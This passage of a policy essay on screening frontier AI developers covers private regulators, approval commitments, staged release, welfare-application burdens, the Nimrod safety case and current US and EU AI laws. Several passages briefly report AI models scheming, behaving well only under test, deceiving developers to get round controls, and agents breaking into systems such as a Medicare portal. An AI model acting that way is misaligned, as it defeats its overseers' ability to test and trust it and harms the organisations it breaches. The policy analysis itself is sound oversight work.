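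| Who checks the auditor or regulator | The state, but rarely | Engineering colleges, which repeat 20% of readings | The government, which measures results |

The proposal differs from the old system mainly in the last row, so it depends heavily on the government's checks. Hadfield and Clark recognise this and cite the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when the law shielded the agencies from liability for their errors and the government didn't formally oversee them. They also cite the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which happened after inspectors had repeatedly warned that the US aviation regulator's oversight was inadequate.

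A government can judge private regulators by their results when failures are common. It can count car accidents, for example, and compare the regulators' records. It can't do this for biological weapons, because it hopes never to see a case. Hadfield and Clark suggest that an expert group should instead decide whether a private regulator's methods justify high confidence that a model wouldn't help somebody make such a weapon. The government would then be judging the quality of tests, much as it would if it reviewed the developer's safety case itself. Repeating a random sample of the tests would give the experts firmer evidence.

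The market for regulating frontier AI might also be too small. Hadfield and Clark say that competition will be difficult to sustain if only two or three companies make a particular kind of AI. With six frontier developers and three private regulators, each regulator would have two clients on average. It would lose half its business if one left, so it would have a strong reason to keep both happy. The government might also hesitate to revoke a licence if that left only two regulators.

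One claimed advantage of private regulators is that a government could oversee five or ten of them instead of a thousand companies. This makes sense for banks or employers that use AI, but there are only a handful of frontier developers. For frontier developers, private regulators would be useful mainly for their expertise. A government could buy that expertise and assign the regulators to developers itself, but the regulators would then have less reason to find methods that developers prefer.

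### Committing to refuse

Honest auditors accomplish little if the regulator approves the system despite their findings. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) studies how the outcome depends on who controls testing and approval. In its model, a company pays for research on its product, everyone sees the results as they arrive, and the company profits from approval whether the product is good or bad. The paper compares three arrangements, guided by the history of US drug regulation.

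In the first arrangement, the company decides when to stop testing and makes a single take-it-or-leave-it request for approval. It stops as soon as the evidence is just good enough for the regulator to accept. For example, suppose 60 of 100 systems are safe. Society gains 100 from approving a safe system and loses 900 from approving an unsafe one, so the regulator breaks even on a system with a 90% chance of being safe.

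If testing is free, companies will test each system until the probability that it is safe reaches 90% or the evidence rules out approval. All 60 safe systems and about seven unsafe ones will reach 90%, so the regulator will approve two thirds of the systems. The benefits of the safe systems, 6,000, will be offset by an equal amount of harm from the unsafe ones, leaving society no better off than if the regulator had refused them all. If the regulator could commit to requiring conclusive evidence of safety, it would approve only the 60 safe systems, for a gain of 6,000.

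In the second arrangement, the regulator can ask for more research but can't commit to a standard in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration gained this kind of power in 1938, after a drug containing a toxic solvent killed more than 100 people. Because the company pays for the research, the regulator tends to ask for too much of it. Companies expect this and abandon promising products early.

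The third arrangement lets the regulator commit to a standard before research starts, as the agency has been able to do since 1962. Henry and Ottaviani find that it should choose a *lower* standard than it would end up demanding without a commitment. Companies then test for longer before giving up, and both sides do better. The regulator must therefore commit to approving a system that meets the standard, as well as to refusing weak evidence, because safe developers won't pay for the tests without a promise of approval if they meet it.

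In the model, a regulator that cannot commit in advance is too demanding. An AI regulator may instead be too lenient, because by the time a system fails its evaluation, the developer has built it and customers are waiting. Suppose an evaluation costs the developer $20 million, approval is worth $1 billion, and unsafe systems pass 1% of the time. A developer with an unsafe system expects to lose $10 million by applying. If it thinks there is a 10% chance that the regulator will waive a failure, its chance of approval rises to almost 11%, and it expects to gain $89 million. It would therefore apply even if the regulator never grants a waiver.

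A law that sets the standard in advance and forbids waivers would make the threat of refusal more believable, but it could also force the regulator to refuse a safe system because of a badly designed test. Letting the developer apply again with new evidence, at its own expense, is probably a better remedy than letting officials make exceptions.

Henry and Ottaviani also find that giving the company control is often better for society when testing is expensive or delay is harmful. A demanding regulator ignores the company's profits and leads the company to give up too soon, which can keep good drugs from patients. This result transfers poorly to frontier AI. The model assumes that all test results are public and that the company starts out knowing no more than the regulator, so it leaves out the main reason for distrusting AI developers. An evaluation also costs little compared with the harm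 from a catastrophe, although the harm from a long delay to a useful model may not be small by comparison.

### Releasing a system in stages

A regulator can also learn about a system by letting a limited number of people use it. Guerreiro and colleagues propose a two-stage policy. The regulator first decides whether to permit full release or only a trial with a fixed number of users. After a trial, it uses the results to decide whether the developer can release the system to everyone or must withdraw it.

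The regulator never has to find out what the developer believes, whereas the other policies considered all depend on those beliefs. If developers must pay for the harm they cause, an optimistic developer releases too much because it expects to pay little. A tax that charged optimists more could correct this, but then every developer would claim to be a pessimist.

A limit on users avoids the problem. In the model, developers are never more worried about the risks than society is, so they all want at least as many trial users as the regulator would permit, and they fill the trial to its limit whatever they privately expect.

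The size of the trial involves a trade-off between learning and harm. Suppose a product has 100 million potential users, and knowing whether it is safe would be worth $100 million. Each trial user causes an average of $100 in harm, after subtracting the benefits. A trial with one million users is certain to settle the question, and smaller ones may do so:

| Trial users | Chance of learning | Average value of what is learned | Expected harm | Net benefit |
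|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62,500 | 25% | $25 million | $6.25 million | $18.75 million |
| 250,000 | 50% | $50 million | $25 million | $25 million |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | $100 million | $100 million | $0 |

With these numbers, 250,000 users is the best choice. A developer that expected only half as much harm would want a million. The regulator can set the limit at 250,000 without knowing how much harm the developer expects, though it needs its own estimates of the harm and of how much the trial will reveal.

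Guerreiro and colleagues say that when they first presented the idea, people often found it implausible that a company would restrict a release to learn about the risks to society. In April 2026, Anthropic did something similar with Project Glasswing, a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model. This shows that a limited release is practical, but Anthropic itself decided to restrict the release and what to do next, whereas the proposal would give both decisions to the regulator.

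Delaying the second decision until after the trial also gives the developer a reason to finish the trial, because it needs the results to reach the rest of its market. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the US regulator approved in 2008, whose makers had promised further studies once the drugs were on sale. Five years later, the makers had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments.

Guerreiro and colleagues stress that the trial's purpose is to produce information that neither side had. It doesn't screen developers the way a costly document or a difficult test does. It addresses honest disagreement well, but concealment less completely. A developer that knows about a fault could choose trial users who are unlikely to trigger it, or leave incidents out of its report. The regulator would still need auditors to check who the users were and what happened to them.

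Some harms are also too rare for a trial to reveal. If one user in ten million would use an AI model to attack a power grid, a trial with 250,000 users has about a 2.5% chance of including such a person. Full release to 100 million people would include about ten. The trial's chance is even lower if the developer vets its users, since vetting keeps out the people the regulator is worried about. The model allows for an extreme case in which only full release is certain to produce the information.

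Other harms appear only when many people use a system at once. In the model, total harm grows in proportion to the number of users, so the regulator can estimate it by scaling up the results of a small trial. That estimate would be wrong if, for example, a few hundred investors could safely follow an AI system's advice but a million of them would all sell at once and crash the market. A trial may also end before slower harms appear, since some take years. A system may also behave differently after the trial. Carpenter and Ezell warn that training might encourage advanced models to behave well in tests but not in ordinary use, and that modifications after approval can change a system's risks.

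Staged release is least useful when the regulator can't reverse the first stage. If a developer publishes an AI system's weights, people can keep copies after the regulator orders it withdrawn, and a single trial user could do permanent damage with a dangerous enough system. When the theoretical model assumes that release is irreversible, a trial has no value because nobody can act on its results. The regulator should then allow the system if its expected benefits outweigh its expected harms, and otherwise forbid it. The regulator has to decide before anyone outside the company has used the system, so it must rely on the developer's own evidence.

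## What costly paperwork has revealed in other fields

A government that wants to give money to poor households has a problem much like an AI regulator's, because it can't see how much each household has to live on. Economists have tested whether a burdensome application helps it identify the poor households. Nobody has run a comparable experiment on safety cases, so the evidence about them comes mostly from accident inquiries and the opinions of people who work with them.

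### Who a burdensome application keeps away

In 1982 the economists Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser argued that making people go to some trouble for a benefit can direct it to those who need it most. Their argument works best when the trouble takes time, since a well-paid person gives up more earnings per hour. Suppose a payment of $20 requires a five-hour wait. Someone who earns $1 an hour gives up $5, and someone who earns $6 an hour gives up $30, so only the poorer person joins the queue. The five hours are wasted, but the government no longer pays people who don't need the money, and this gain can exceed the loss.

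The argument fails if the burden costs the poorer person more. Suppose applicants have to fill in a long form instead of waiting. The poorer person, who has little schooling, might need 25 hours, at a cost of $25, while the better-paid person needs two hours, at a cost of $12. Then only the better-paid person applies. *Who Is Screened Out?* (Deshpande and Li, 2019) shows that Nichols and Zeckhauser's own framework gives this opposite result when applying takes mental effort that less able people find harder.

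In *Self-Targeting* (2016), Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues worked with the Indonesian government to test the idea in 400 villages. The programme they studied paid poor families about $130 a year for six years. Officials can't easily observe how much a household spends, so they estimate it from about 30 simpler facts, such as the size of the house and whether the family owns a motorbike.

In 200 of the villages, the statistics office followed its usual procedure. It listed likely households, interviewed them at home and automatically enrolled those that passed the asset test. In the other 200, which the researchers picked at random, households that wanted the money had to go to a registration site and take the same test there. At most, they missed half a day's work, travelled a few kilometres and queued for a few hours.

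In the villages that required applications, the families who got the money were much poorer, consuming 21% less per person than recipients in the other villages. The poorest households were also twice as likely to receive it, even though only about 60% of them applied. Alatas and colleagues estimate that, for the same budget, requiring an application reduced the poverty gap (how far poor people fall below the poverty line) by 29 to 41% more, after counting the cost to everyone who applied.

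Better-off households stayed away mainly because they expected to fail the asset test. Applying cost little compared with the money on offer, so the cost alone would not have kept many people away. Drug companies with ineffective drugs have the same reason not to pay for a trial, since they expect the drugs to fail it.

But the deterrent was stronger than the money at stake would suggest. A household with more than twice the income limit could still have a 5 to 10% chance of passing. Six years of payments come to $780, so even a 5% chance was worth $39. Judging by what families in the study spent, half a day's work for such a household was probably worth about $5, so by the C/V rule it should have applied. Households that didn't may have underestimated their chances or disliked queueing. A frontier developer with billions at stake would weigh its chances against the cost of applying more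 carefully.

Applicants were also poorer than their possessions suggested, so the government learned something from their decision to apply that it couldn't have learned by giving everyone the asset test. If AI developers behaved similarly, a regulator could learn about faults that its evaluations don't cover from a company's decision to seek approval. But this works only if those faults give the developer some reason not to seek it.

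Making the application more burdensome didn't help separate the poor from the rich. When the researchers put some registration sites further away, fewer people applied, but the longer journey put off rich and poor about equally. The working-paper version of *Self-Targeting* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2013) also describes requiring both husband and wife to attend in some villages, which didn't improve the sorting either.

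### When the burden keeps out the wrong people

In the United States, Deshpande and Li found that a heavier burden made the sorting worse. They studied 118 closures of Social Security offices, comparing areas that lost their nearest office with areas that would lose theirs several years later. Staff at these offices help people apply for disability benefits but don't decide who is disabled, so a closure makes applying harder without changing the medical standard.

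After a closure, applications in the surrounding area fell by 10% and the number of people who received benefits fell by 16%. A typical postal area lost 3.3 applications and 2.6 approvals per quarter. These figures imply a starting level of about 33 applications and 16 approvals, so the approval rate fell from about 49% to 46%. If approvals fell only because people stopped applying, nearly 80% of those who gave up would have qualified.

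The closures most affected people with moderately severe conditions, little education and low earnings. These people often need help with the paperwork, which requires details of their treatment, medical tests and work history. Longer journeys accounted for only 4% of the fall in applications, crowding at neighbouring offices for just over half, and other difficulties in switching offices for the rest.

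The results in the two countries probably differ largely because applying took different kinds of effort. Indonesian households had to turn up and answer questions, while American applicants had to assemble a file. The Indonesian study also compared applying with not having to apply at all, whereas Americans already faced a long application before any office closed. Many Americans who expected to be turned down had probably stayed away already, so the extra trouble mostly put off people with a reasonable claim.

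Not every burden in the United States has this effect. Deshpande and Li cite an experiment by Amy Finkelstein and Matthew Notowidigdo, who offered people help applying for food assistance. The people who enrolled because of the help were, on average, healthier and qualified for smaller payments, which suggests that the paperwork had mainly been deterring the less needy.

Whether the closures were worthwhile also depends on whom the government wants to help. Deshpande and Li estimate that the closures cost society 5.4 times as much as they saved, a net loss of $1.2 billion. But if the government wanted to help only people with the most severe disabilities, the closures did more good than harm, because they discouraged people with milder conditions from applying.

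Writing a safety case is much more like assembling a disability claim than like standing in a queue. A small developer with a safe system might struggle because nobody there has written one before, while a large company with an unsafe system can hire people who have. Companies are better than disability applicants at getting help with forms, so I expect the effect to be weaker. Still, the Indonesian result gives a regulator little reason to demand more documentation than it needs. A modest application worked there because it came with a test that richer households usually failed.

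### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board, although it had been declared safe in its safety case. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that the crew couldn't reach.

The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry, the Nimrod Review, which reported in 2009. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) says the Ministry of Defence outsourced the document entirely to the aircraft's manufacturer, which took four years and charged several hundred thousand pounds. None of the people who flew and maintained the fleet at its base, RAF Kinloss, helped write it, and very few knew it existed.

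The danger was fairly simple. Design changes since the 1960s had left fuel close to pipes at about 400 degrees, in a bay with no fire-extinguishing system. The fleet had leaked fuel repeatedly in the 1970s and 1980s, but people had come to see the leaks as normal. The safety case didn't address the missing fire protection. When the ministry accepted the safety case, about 40% of the risks in it, including the one that destroyed the aircraft, were still open or lacked proper safeguards.

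Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review* quotes the inquiry's verdict that the safety case was "a lamentable job from start to finish". Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*, which reprints part of the inquiry's summary, describes handover meetings in 2004 at which the manufacturer, BAE Systems, gave the impression that it had finished the task. BAE deliberately didn't tell its customer how many hazards it had left open, many with only a vague recommendation for further work.

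The reviewers could have found this out. The ministry had its own project team for the aircraft, and the defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* reports that the inquiry thought it unfortunate that neither had asked "some intelligent questions". Haddon-Cave says the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. The ministry was going through a major reorganisation and budget cuts at the time.

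Asking BAE what share of the hazards were still open would have forced it to admit to about 40% or tell a lie that anyone with the hazard list could expose. That many open hazards would have been a good reason not to sign that afternoon, though they wouldn't have proved that the aircraft was dangerous.

The cost of the Nimrod safety case revealed nothing about the aircraft, because the customer paid BAE to write it. The expense therefore gave BAE no reason to admit that the Nimrod was unsafe. Haddon-Cave thinks that consultants often made military safety cases longer to justify their invoices. AI developers pay for their own safety cases, so they lack this incentive to lengthen them, but they still pay far less than a successful release is worth.

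Haddon-Cave found similar problems in military safety cases generally. The cases treated trivial and catastrophic hazards alike, and auditors checked whether the authors had followed the right process but not whether the argument was any good. He notes that Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash had heard similar criticisms of the railways. One former inspector told Cullen that auditors followed paper trails when they should have checked what was happening on the ground.

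Investigators look hardest at safety cases for things that crash, so we can't tell from the Nimrod how often such documents fail. Haddon-Cave still considers them invaluable when people use them properly. He wanted the armed forces to write their own, keep them short and involve the people who operate the equipment. He also proposed calling them "risk cases", so that authors would think about managing risks instead of assuming safety. The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, according to *5 years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014), a presentation by the UK's military aviation regulator, the MAA. The new name was one of the four it rejected.

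### Does arguing for safety cloud people's judgement?

Haddon-Cave proposed the new name to solve a problem that better auditing wouldn't. Engineers often draw a safety case as a diagram, with a claim such as "the aircraft is safe" at the top and supporting claims and evidence below. He warns that this can be self-fulfilling, because the author starts with the answer and looks for ways to reach it.

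Nancy Leveson, an engineering professor at MIT, made this objection in a 2011 paper, *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*. She worried about *confirmation bias*, people's tendency to look for evidence that supports what they already believe and to discount the rest. An engineer whose job is to show that a system is safe may accept a reassuring test at once but search for a flaw in an alarming one, without intending to mislead anyone.

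Leveson also claimed that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had seen "much higher accident rates". Britain had introduced safety cases offshore after the 1988 Piper Alpha fire, which killed 167 people. Peter Wilkinson, a consultant who had regulated North Sea oil platforms, disputes her claim in *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, a review with the same title as her paper. He points out that she gave no source and says that published North Sea data don't support it.

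Wilkinson is right that the claim needed a source, but his own data can't show whether it is true. The series he cites begins in the late 1990s, several years after the safety case rules took effect, so it can't be used to compare the periods before and after them. Ordinary injury statistics don't help much either because, as he notes, they don't track the risk of a major disaster, and disasters are too rare to provide useful statistics themselves.

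Wilkinson accepts Leveson's point about confirmation bias, but answers that somebody else must challenge the document. This is why British and Australian offshore rules strongly emphasize rigorous examination by the regulator. He thinks Leveson relied too heavily on the Nimrod case, where that challenge was missing. This seems a fair reply, provided the regulator has people who can do the job. Wilkinson believes British and Australian regulators had higher status and better pay than American ones, at least in the past.

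Wilkinson quotes a 2003 review for the British regulator by the consultancy Vectra as evidence that safety cases help. The review found good support for the view that the offshore rules had improved how companies identify and control hazards. Some companies had never thought about their operations in such a structured way. But the review collected *perceived* benefits, and some companies doubted that the benefits were worth the cost. Wilkinson also helped develop the British rules, so he isn't a neutral judge of them.

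He writes that experienced regulators have mostly fixed the weaknesses that Leveson describes. The Hazards Forum's *Risk, regulation and innovation* is less positive about the offshore industry, where safety cases now run to 400 to 800 pages and very few workers will ever read one. Haddon-Cave made the same complaint about the armed forces.

### How little anyone has measured

The engineers who know safety cases best agree that the evidence for them is poor. Researchers at the University of York developed much of the modern method. In *Safety Cases*, a paper from the university, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins found almost no serious research on whether safety cases are worth the effort. The main study relied on interviews and existing literature. They considered reports from big projects that had used safety cases successfully to be little more than detailed anecdotes.

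Habli and colleagues don't conclude that safety cases are useless. Most other safety work is also hard to test, because accidents are rare and no company wants to pay for two complete safety programmes just to compare them. Safety cases are also hard to study because few are public. Habli and colleagues reject some criticisms, such as the idea that engineers only write safety cases at the end of development, but they consider confirmation bias a credible risk.

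Habli and colleagues propose comparing safety cases with other ways of doing the same job. For aircraft software, for example, one project might write a structured safety argument, another might keep a detailed hazard list, and a third might follow the industry's software standard. Researchers would then assess how well each team understood its software's faults and count safety incidents over five years. Habli and colleagues suspect that a more rigorous argument would make little difference for software with a familiar function, such as wheel braking, but could help when the function is new, such as an aircraft taxiing by itself.

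If this is right, a careful argument would be most useful for a technology like frontier AI. But with frontier AI, the people writing the argument also have the least experience to draw on.

Even a successful study of this kind would show only that safety cases make systems safer. A regulator also needs to know whether it can tell safe systems from unsafe ones by reading their safety cases. Researchers could test this more cheaply by giving reviewers safety cases for some sound systems and some that the researchers know have serious faults. Suppose half the systems are faulty, and reviewers approve 90% of the sound ones and 80% of the faulty ones. An approved system then has a 53% chance of being sound, barely above the 50% chance it had before review. If reviewers approved only 20% of the faulty ones, the chance would be 82%.

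The researchers in Gujarat could measure the honesty of pollution audits because they sent a second team to repeat the readings. Habli and colleagues describe no evidence that includes a similar check on safety cases.

### The same dispute about AI

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, has a worry about AI that closely resembles Leveson's. In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, he argues that asking researchers to explain why a model is safe would harm their thinking. He expects the harm to be worse at AI companies because they probably wouldn't stop if they failed to make a good case. Their staff would then feel pressure to make a weak argument look strong.

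He would rather have companies publish a *risk report*, which collects the strongest evidence for and against danger. It would cover incidents, broken commitments, interviews with employees and risks that nobody has enough evidence to rule out. It wouldn't have to conclude how safe the model is. Outside experts with no financial interest would review the report, check what the company had removed before publication and add their own comments.

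Greenblatt takes seriously the objection that this lets developers off too lightly. Evidence about AI risk will probably be sparse, and companies can hide bad news or avoid looking for it. Sparse evidence is a reason to stop if developers have to prove safety, but a reason to carry on if critics have to prove danger. He agrees that developers should bear the burden of proof, but expects most to respond with bad safety cases and doubts that a bad safety case would make anyone act.

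I think the choice between a safety case and a risk report depends on whether the regulator can refuse approval. A regulator with that power can reject a weak safety case, which gives the developer a good reason to find better evidence. Otherwise, a failed safety case changes little, and the public may learn more from a risk report. The regulator could also demand both. Greenblatt suggests that a company might include a safety case in its risk report, where others could criticise it.

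Greenblatt admits that a risk report doesn't remove the temptation to make the company look good. Employees who expect their managers to publish the report may be careful about what they say in an interview. But an employee asked to list reasons for concern has done the job badly if the list is empty, whereas someone writing a safety case may see an empty list as success.

Safety engineers have a different complaint about how AI companies use safety cases. Feakins and colleagues point out that supporters justify safety cases by their use in nuclear power, aviation and other dangerous industries. If AI developers borrow the name but not the methods, that experience no longer supports what they are doing. The argument is sound, but the experience is weaker support than the paper implies. Habli co-wrote both this paper and the earlier one that found so little evidence.

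Their main criticism is that AI safety cases begin when the model is already finished. To keep a model from helping someone make a biological weapon, they would have the developer start by removing dangerous facts from the training data. The developer can't remove them all, so it would also train the model to refuse harmful requests and then add safeguards for those that still get through. Finally, a named person would have to decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

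Feakins and colleagues give an example of such a remaining risk. OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that a training method could reduce scheming from over 10% to under 1%. An AI company might rightly present this as a success, but a safety engineer would also want to know who accepted the remaining risk and why.

They also object to writing a separate safety case for each stage, such as one for pretraining, because decisions at one stage affect the risks at another. And they disagree with the suggestion that a company's safety culture matters mainly for less capable models. If engineers can't fully understand a powerful system, they depend even more on colleagues who will report something odd.

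The Nimrod gives their argument some support. Its safety case was written from old documents decades after the design, when changing the aircraft would have been expensive. Haddon-Cave agrees with two York engineers, John McDermid and Tim Kelly, that trying to reconstruct the safety case an old system should have had does more harm than good. They would look for its present hazards instead. The developer of a finished AI model has similar reasons to decide that the original choices were fine, even though the model is much newer. The developer has already spent the money and may have customers waiting.

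Starting earlier would probably reduce this pressure, because engineers could still change the design when they found a problem. It would also leave records from before anyone knew the test results. But a team can be too optimistic from the first day, and years of work on an argument may make its members more attached to it. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows which hazards a frontier AI safety case should cover, so an optimistic team could easily leave one out.

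### Hiding a fault and failing to see it

BAE knew it had left many hazards open and didn't say so. The ministry's team and QinetiQ believed the work was complete. Both failures helped an unsafe aircraft keep its safety case, but they need different remedies.

A screen can deter only a developer that knows or suspects that something is wrong. A developer that wrongly but sincerely believes its system is safe will apply as readily as one whose system is safe, though an independent test may still catch the fault.

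| Measure | Developer that hides a fault | Developer that sees no fault |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation that costs more for unsafe systems | May stay out | Applies, expecting a low cost |
| Penalty for false statements | May be deterred | Isn't lying, so has nothing to fear |
| Test that unsafe systems usually fail | May stay out | Applies, and usually fails |
| Critic who looks for faults | May withhold what the critic needs | Can learn that it was wrong |

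A company can also combine the two failures. Suppose ten engineers each estimate the chance that a model has a serious fault. Nine say between 5% and 20%, and the tenth says 0.5%. If the managers ask the tenth to write the safety case, it will be honest but will still mislead the regulator. A heavy penalty for lying makes this choice more attractive, because the engineer with the fewest doubts becomes the safest author for the company. The regulator could ask for all ten estimates, or choose which engineers to interview.

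Sincere mistakes are hard to correct from inside an organization. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff advised that the cyber evaluation could continue. Nothing suggests they were hiding anything, but a safety report based on their judgement that day would have been falsely reassuring.

A reviewer whose assumptions differ from the developer's is more likely to notice what the developer missed. Suppose the developer's team and an outside team each miss 60% of serious faults. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss the same fault only 36% of the time. But if the outside team uses the developer's threat model, tests and list of hazards, it will tend to miss the same faults, and its review may add almost nothing. Kelly, whom Haddon-Cave cites on this point, observes that building the argument in a safety case and attacking it take different skills, and that the skills needed to attack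 it are too often missing.

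## Whether current frontier AI rules can screen developers

By early December 2026, the European Union, California, New York and Illinois had all passed laws that require frontier developers to write safety documentation for their models. None requires a regulator to accept the documentation before a developer releases a model. The documentation can give regulators new information, but the laws give a developer with an unsafe system little reason to stay off the market. Some proposals from companies and governments that autumn would do more to discourage such a developer.

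### What each law makes a developer write

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A code of practice gives the details. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, and Meta refused.

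A developer that signs must send a model report to the European Commission's AI Office, normally by the time it releases the model. In the report, the developer must explain why it considers the remaining risks acceptable, how much safety margin is left and what could invalidate its reasoning. This is close to a safety case, but the developer decides in its own framework how much risk is acceptable, and it can release the model before the AI Office has finished reading the report.

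The code also asks for outside evaluators, unless the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process or the developer can't find anyone qualified. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties for these models since August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself and fine a developer that gives misleading answers. It can also make a developer restrict or withdraw a model, so a developer that submits a weak report could eventually lose its European market, though the model may have been on sale for months by then.

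California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires less. Its central duty, according to a California State Assembly analysis, is that a large developer must write, publish and comply with a safety framework for its frontier models. The developer must also publish a transparency report with each new model. According to the California Legislature's digest of the bill, developers send their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The state could learn from these assessments about models that a company uses only in-house. The law exempts the assessments from public records requests, so a developer risks less by being candid.

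SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Employees who report certain risks get legal protection, and they may recognise false statements that outside readers would miss. But a developer that follows a weak framework still complies with the law. An earlier version of the bill would have added independent audits from 2030. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53, legislators dropped the audits and raised the revenue threshold for large developers to address opposition.

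New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers, a payments industry news site, reports that the act covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. They must also register with the state, so the regulator will at least know which developers to ask for documents.

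A new state office will enforce the act. A research centre at Binghamton University will help the office review the frameworks and will also evaluate advanced AI systems. The centre has $55 million in donations and capital, enough for two of the $20 million evaluations in the earlier example.

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It has similar requirements to California's law but adds independent audits of compliance from 2028. An auditor could discover that a developer never ran the tests it described. But a compliance audit wouldn't establish whether the tests were good enough, because a developer can comply fully with a poor framework.

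### Binding promises and vague ones

Suppose one developer promises not to release a model unless it refuses 95% of the dangerous requests in a named test, while another promises to use "appropriate safeguards". If both release models that refuse 90%, only the first has clearly broken its framework, and therefore the law, so the more specific promise carries more legal risk. A state that makes developers keep their promises will encourage vague ones unless it also decides how specific those promises must be.

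Companies already write some safety documents for the law and use others to make decisions. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. He takes this as proof that the company will write one document for the law and another "for real" if it has to. OpenAI also has two documents. According to OpenAI (2026), its Frontier Governance Framework describes how it meets legal requirements, while its Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond them. OpenAI says the legal framework covers models in external use, but covers only the risks of getting round oversight when models are used internally.

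A company may have an innocent reason for keeping two documents, such as wanting to set itself an ambitious internal target without risking a fine each time it falls short. Even so, the regulator enforces the less ambitious one.

### How the laws compare

Five questions from the models help to show how much each law could reveal:

| Question | EU AI Act and code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
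|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does compliance cost unsafe developers more? | Somewhat, because they must justify the release | Very little | Very little | Very little until audits begin |
| Can the evidence fail? | Yes, but against limits the developer sets | Only against the developer's own framework | Only against the developer's own framework | Only against the developer's own framework |
| Does anyone independent check it? | Usually outside evaluators; the Commission can also test | Nobody has to | A state-backed centre will help review frameworks | Auditors, from 2028 |
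| Is the penalty large against the gain? | The fine isn't, but withdrawal could be | No | No | Not if its fines are like New York's |
| Can the authority stop deployment? | It can order withdrawal, usually after release | It has no approval stage or emergency shutdown power | It has no approval stage | It has no approval stage |

The EU's rules do best on nearly every question, mainly because they require developers to defend a particular release. The American frameworks cover all of a company's models, so a safe and an unsafe developer can publish much the same text.

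The fines can be compared with what a developer gains by releasing a model. RAISE's penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a firm at the law's $500 million threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. The EU can fine such a firm up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, or $15 million. (The Act allows a fine of €15 million if that is more, which comes to roughly the same amount here.)

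Suppose, as before, that holding a model back would cost a developer a tenth of one quarter's revenue. Anthropic's annual revenue is about $50 billion if its fourth quarter matches its third:

| | Firm with $500 million a year | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from releasing the model | $12.5 million | $1.7 billion |
| RAISE, first violation | $1 million | $1 million |
| RAISE, later violation | $3 million | $3 million |
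| EU maximum fine | $15 million | $1.5 billion |

A fine deters a dishonest developer only if the fine multiplied by the chance of detection at least equals the gain. RAISE's fines are too small for either company even if New York catches every violation. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, which is what Anthropic takes in about every eight minutes. At that maximum, the state would have to prove about 1,700 violations to cancel out Anthropic's gain.

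The EU's maximum fine would deter the smaller firm if the chance of detection were at least 83%. It would be slightly too small to deter Anthropic even if detection were certain. The EU bases the fine on revenue from the previous financial year, which makes it smaller relative to current revenue for fast-growing companies. If a company's revenue has tripled since then, 3% of the old figure is 1% of the new one.

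An order to withdraw a model could cost a company much more. If a fifth of Anthropic's revenue came from Europe and it lost all of it for a year, it would lose about $10 billion. A 20% chance of this would cost it $2 billion on average, more than the $1.7 billion it stood to gain. The power to order a withdrawal is probably the strongest deterrent in any of the four laws, provided companies believe the Commission would use it. Withdrawing only one model would cost less, because the company could keep selling its older models.

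These figures exclude lawsuits, which could cost far more than the fines. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 over cyberattacks by its agents. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as arguing that complying with AI legislation shouldn't protect a company from liability. If it did, a developer could use a weak but lawful framework as a defence.

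### Which incidents start the clock

OpenAI told the Australian government about the Medicare break-in 29 days after documenting it. California's 15-day and New York's 72-hour reporting deadlines are both shorter, but they apply only if the event counts as a reportable incident. Under California's SB 53, a loss of control counts as critical only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get round controls counts only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. An agent that reads files on a statistics portal might not meet either definition.

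Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, supports a broader duty in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. If a company's model bypassed another organisation's security without permission and materially accessed that organisation's protected systems or confidential information, the company would have to notify the victim promptly. This rule would probably have covered the Medicare break-in. Lehane published the proposal on 9 September 2026, the day before OpenAI emailed the Australian government.

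### The power to block and the duty to prove safety

An approval gate makes a developer wait when the evidence about safety is inconclusive. A regulator that can block dangerous releases may not have such a gate, in which case the developer can go ahead unless the regulator shows that the release is dangerous.

Suppose an evaluation can have three results, with these invented probabilities:

| Result | Unsafe systems | Safe systems |
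|---|---|---|
| Alarming | 30% | 5% |
| Inconclusive | 50% | 30% |
| Reassuring | 20% | 65% |

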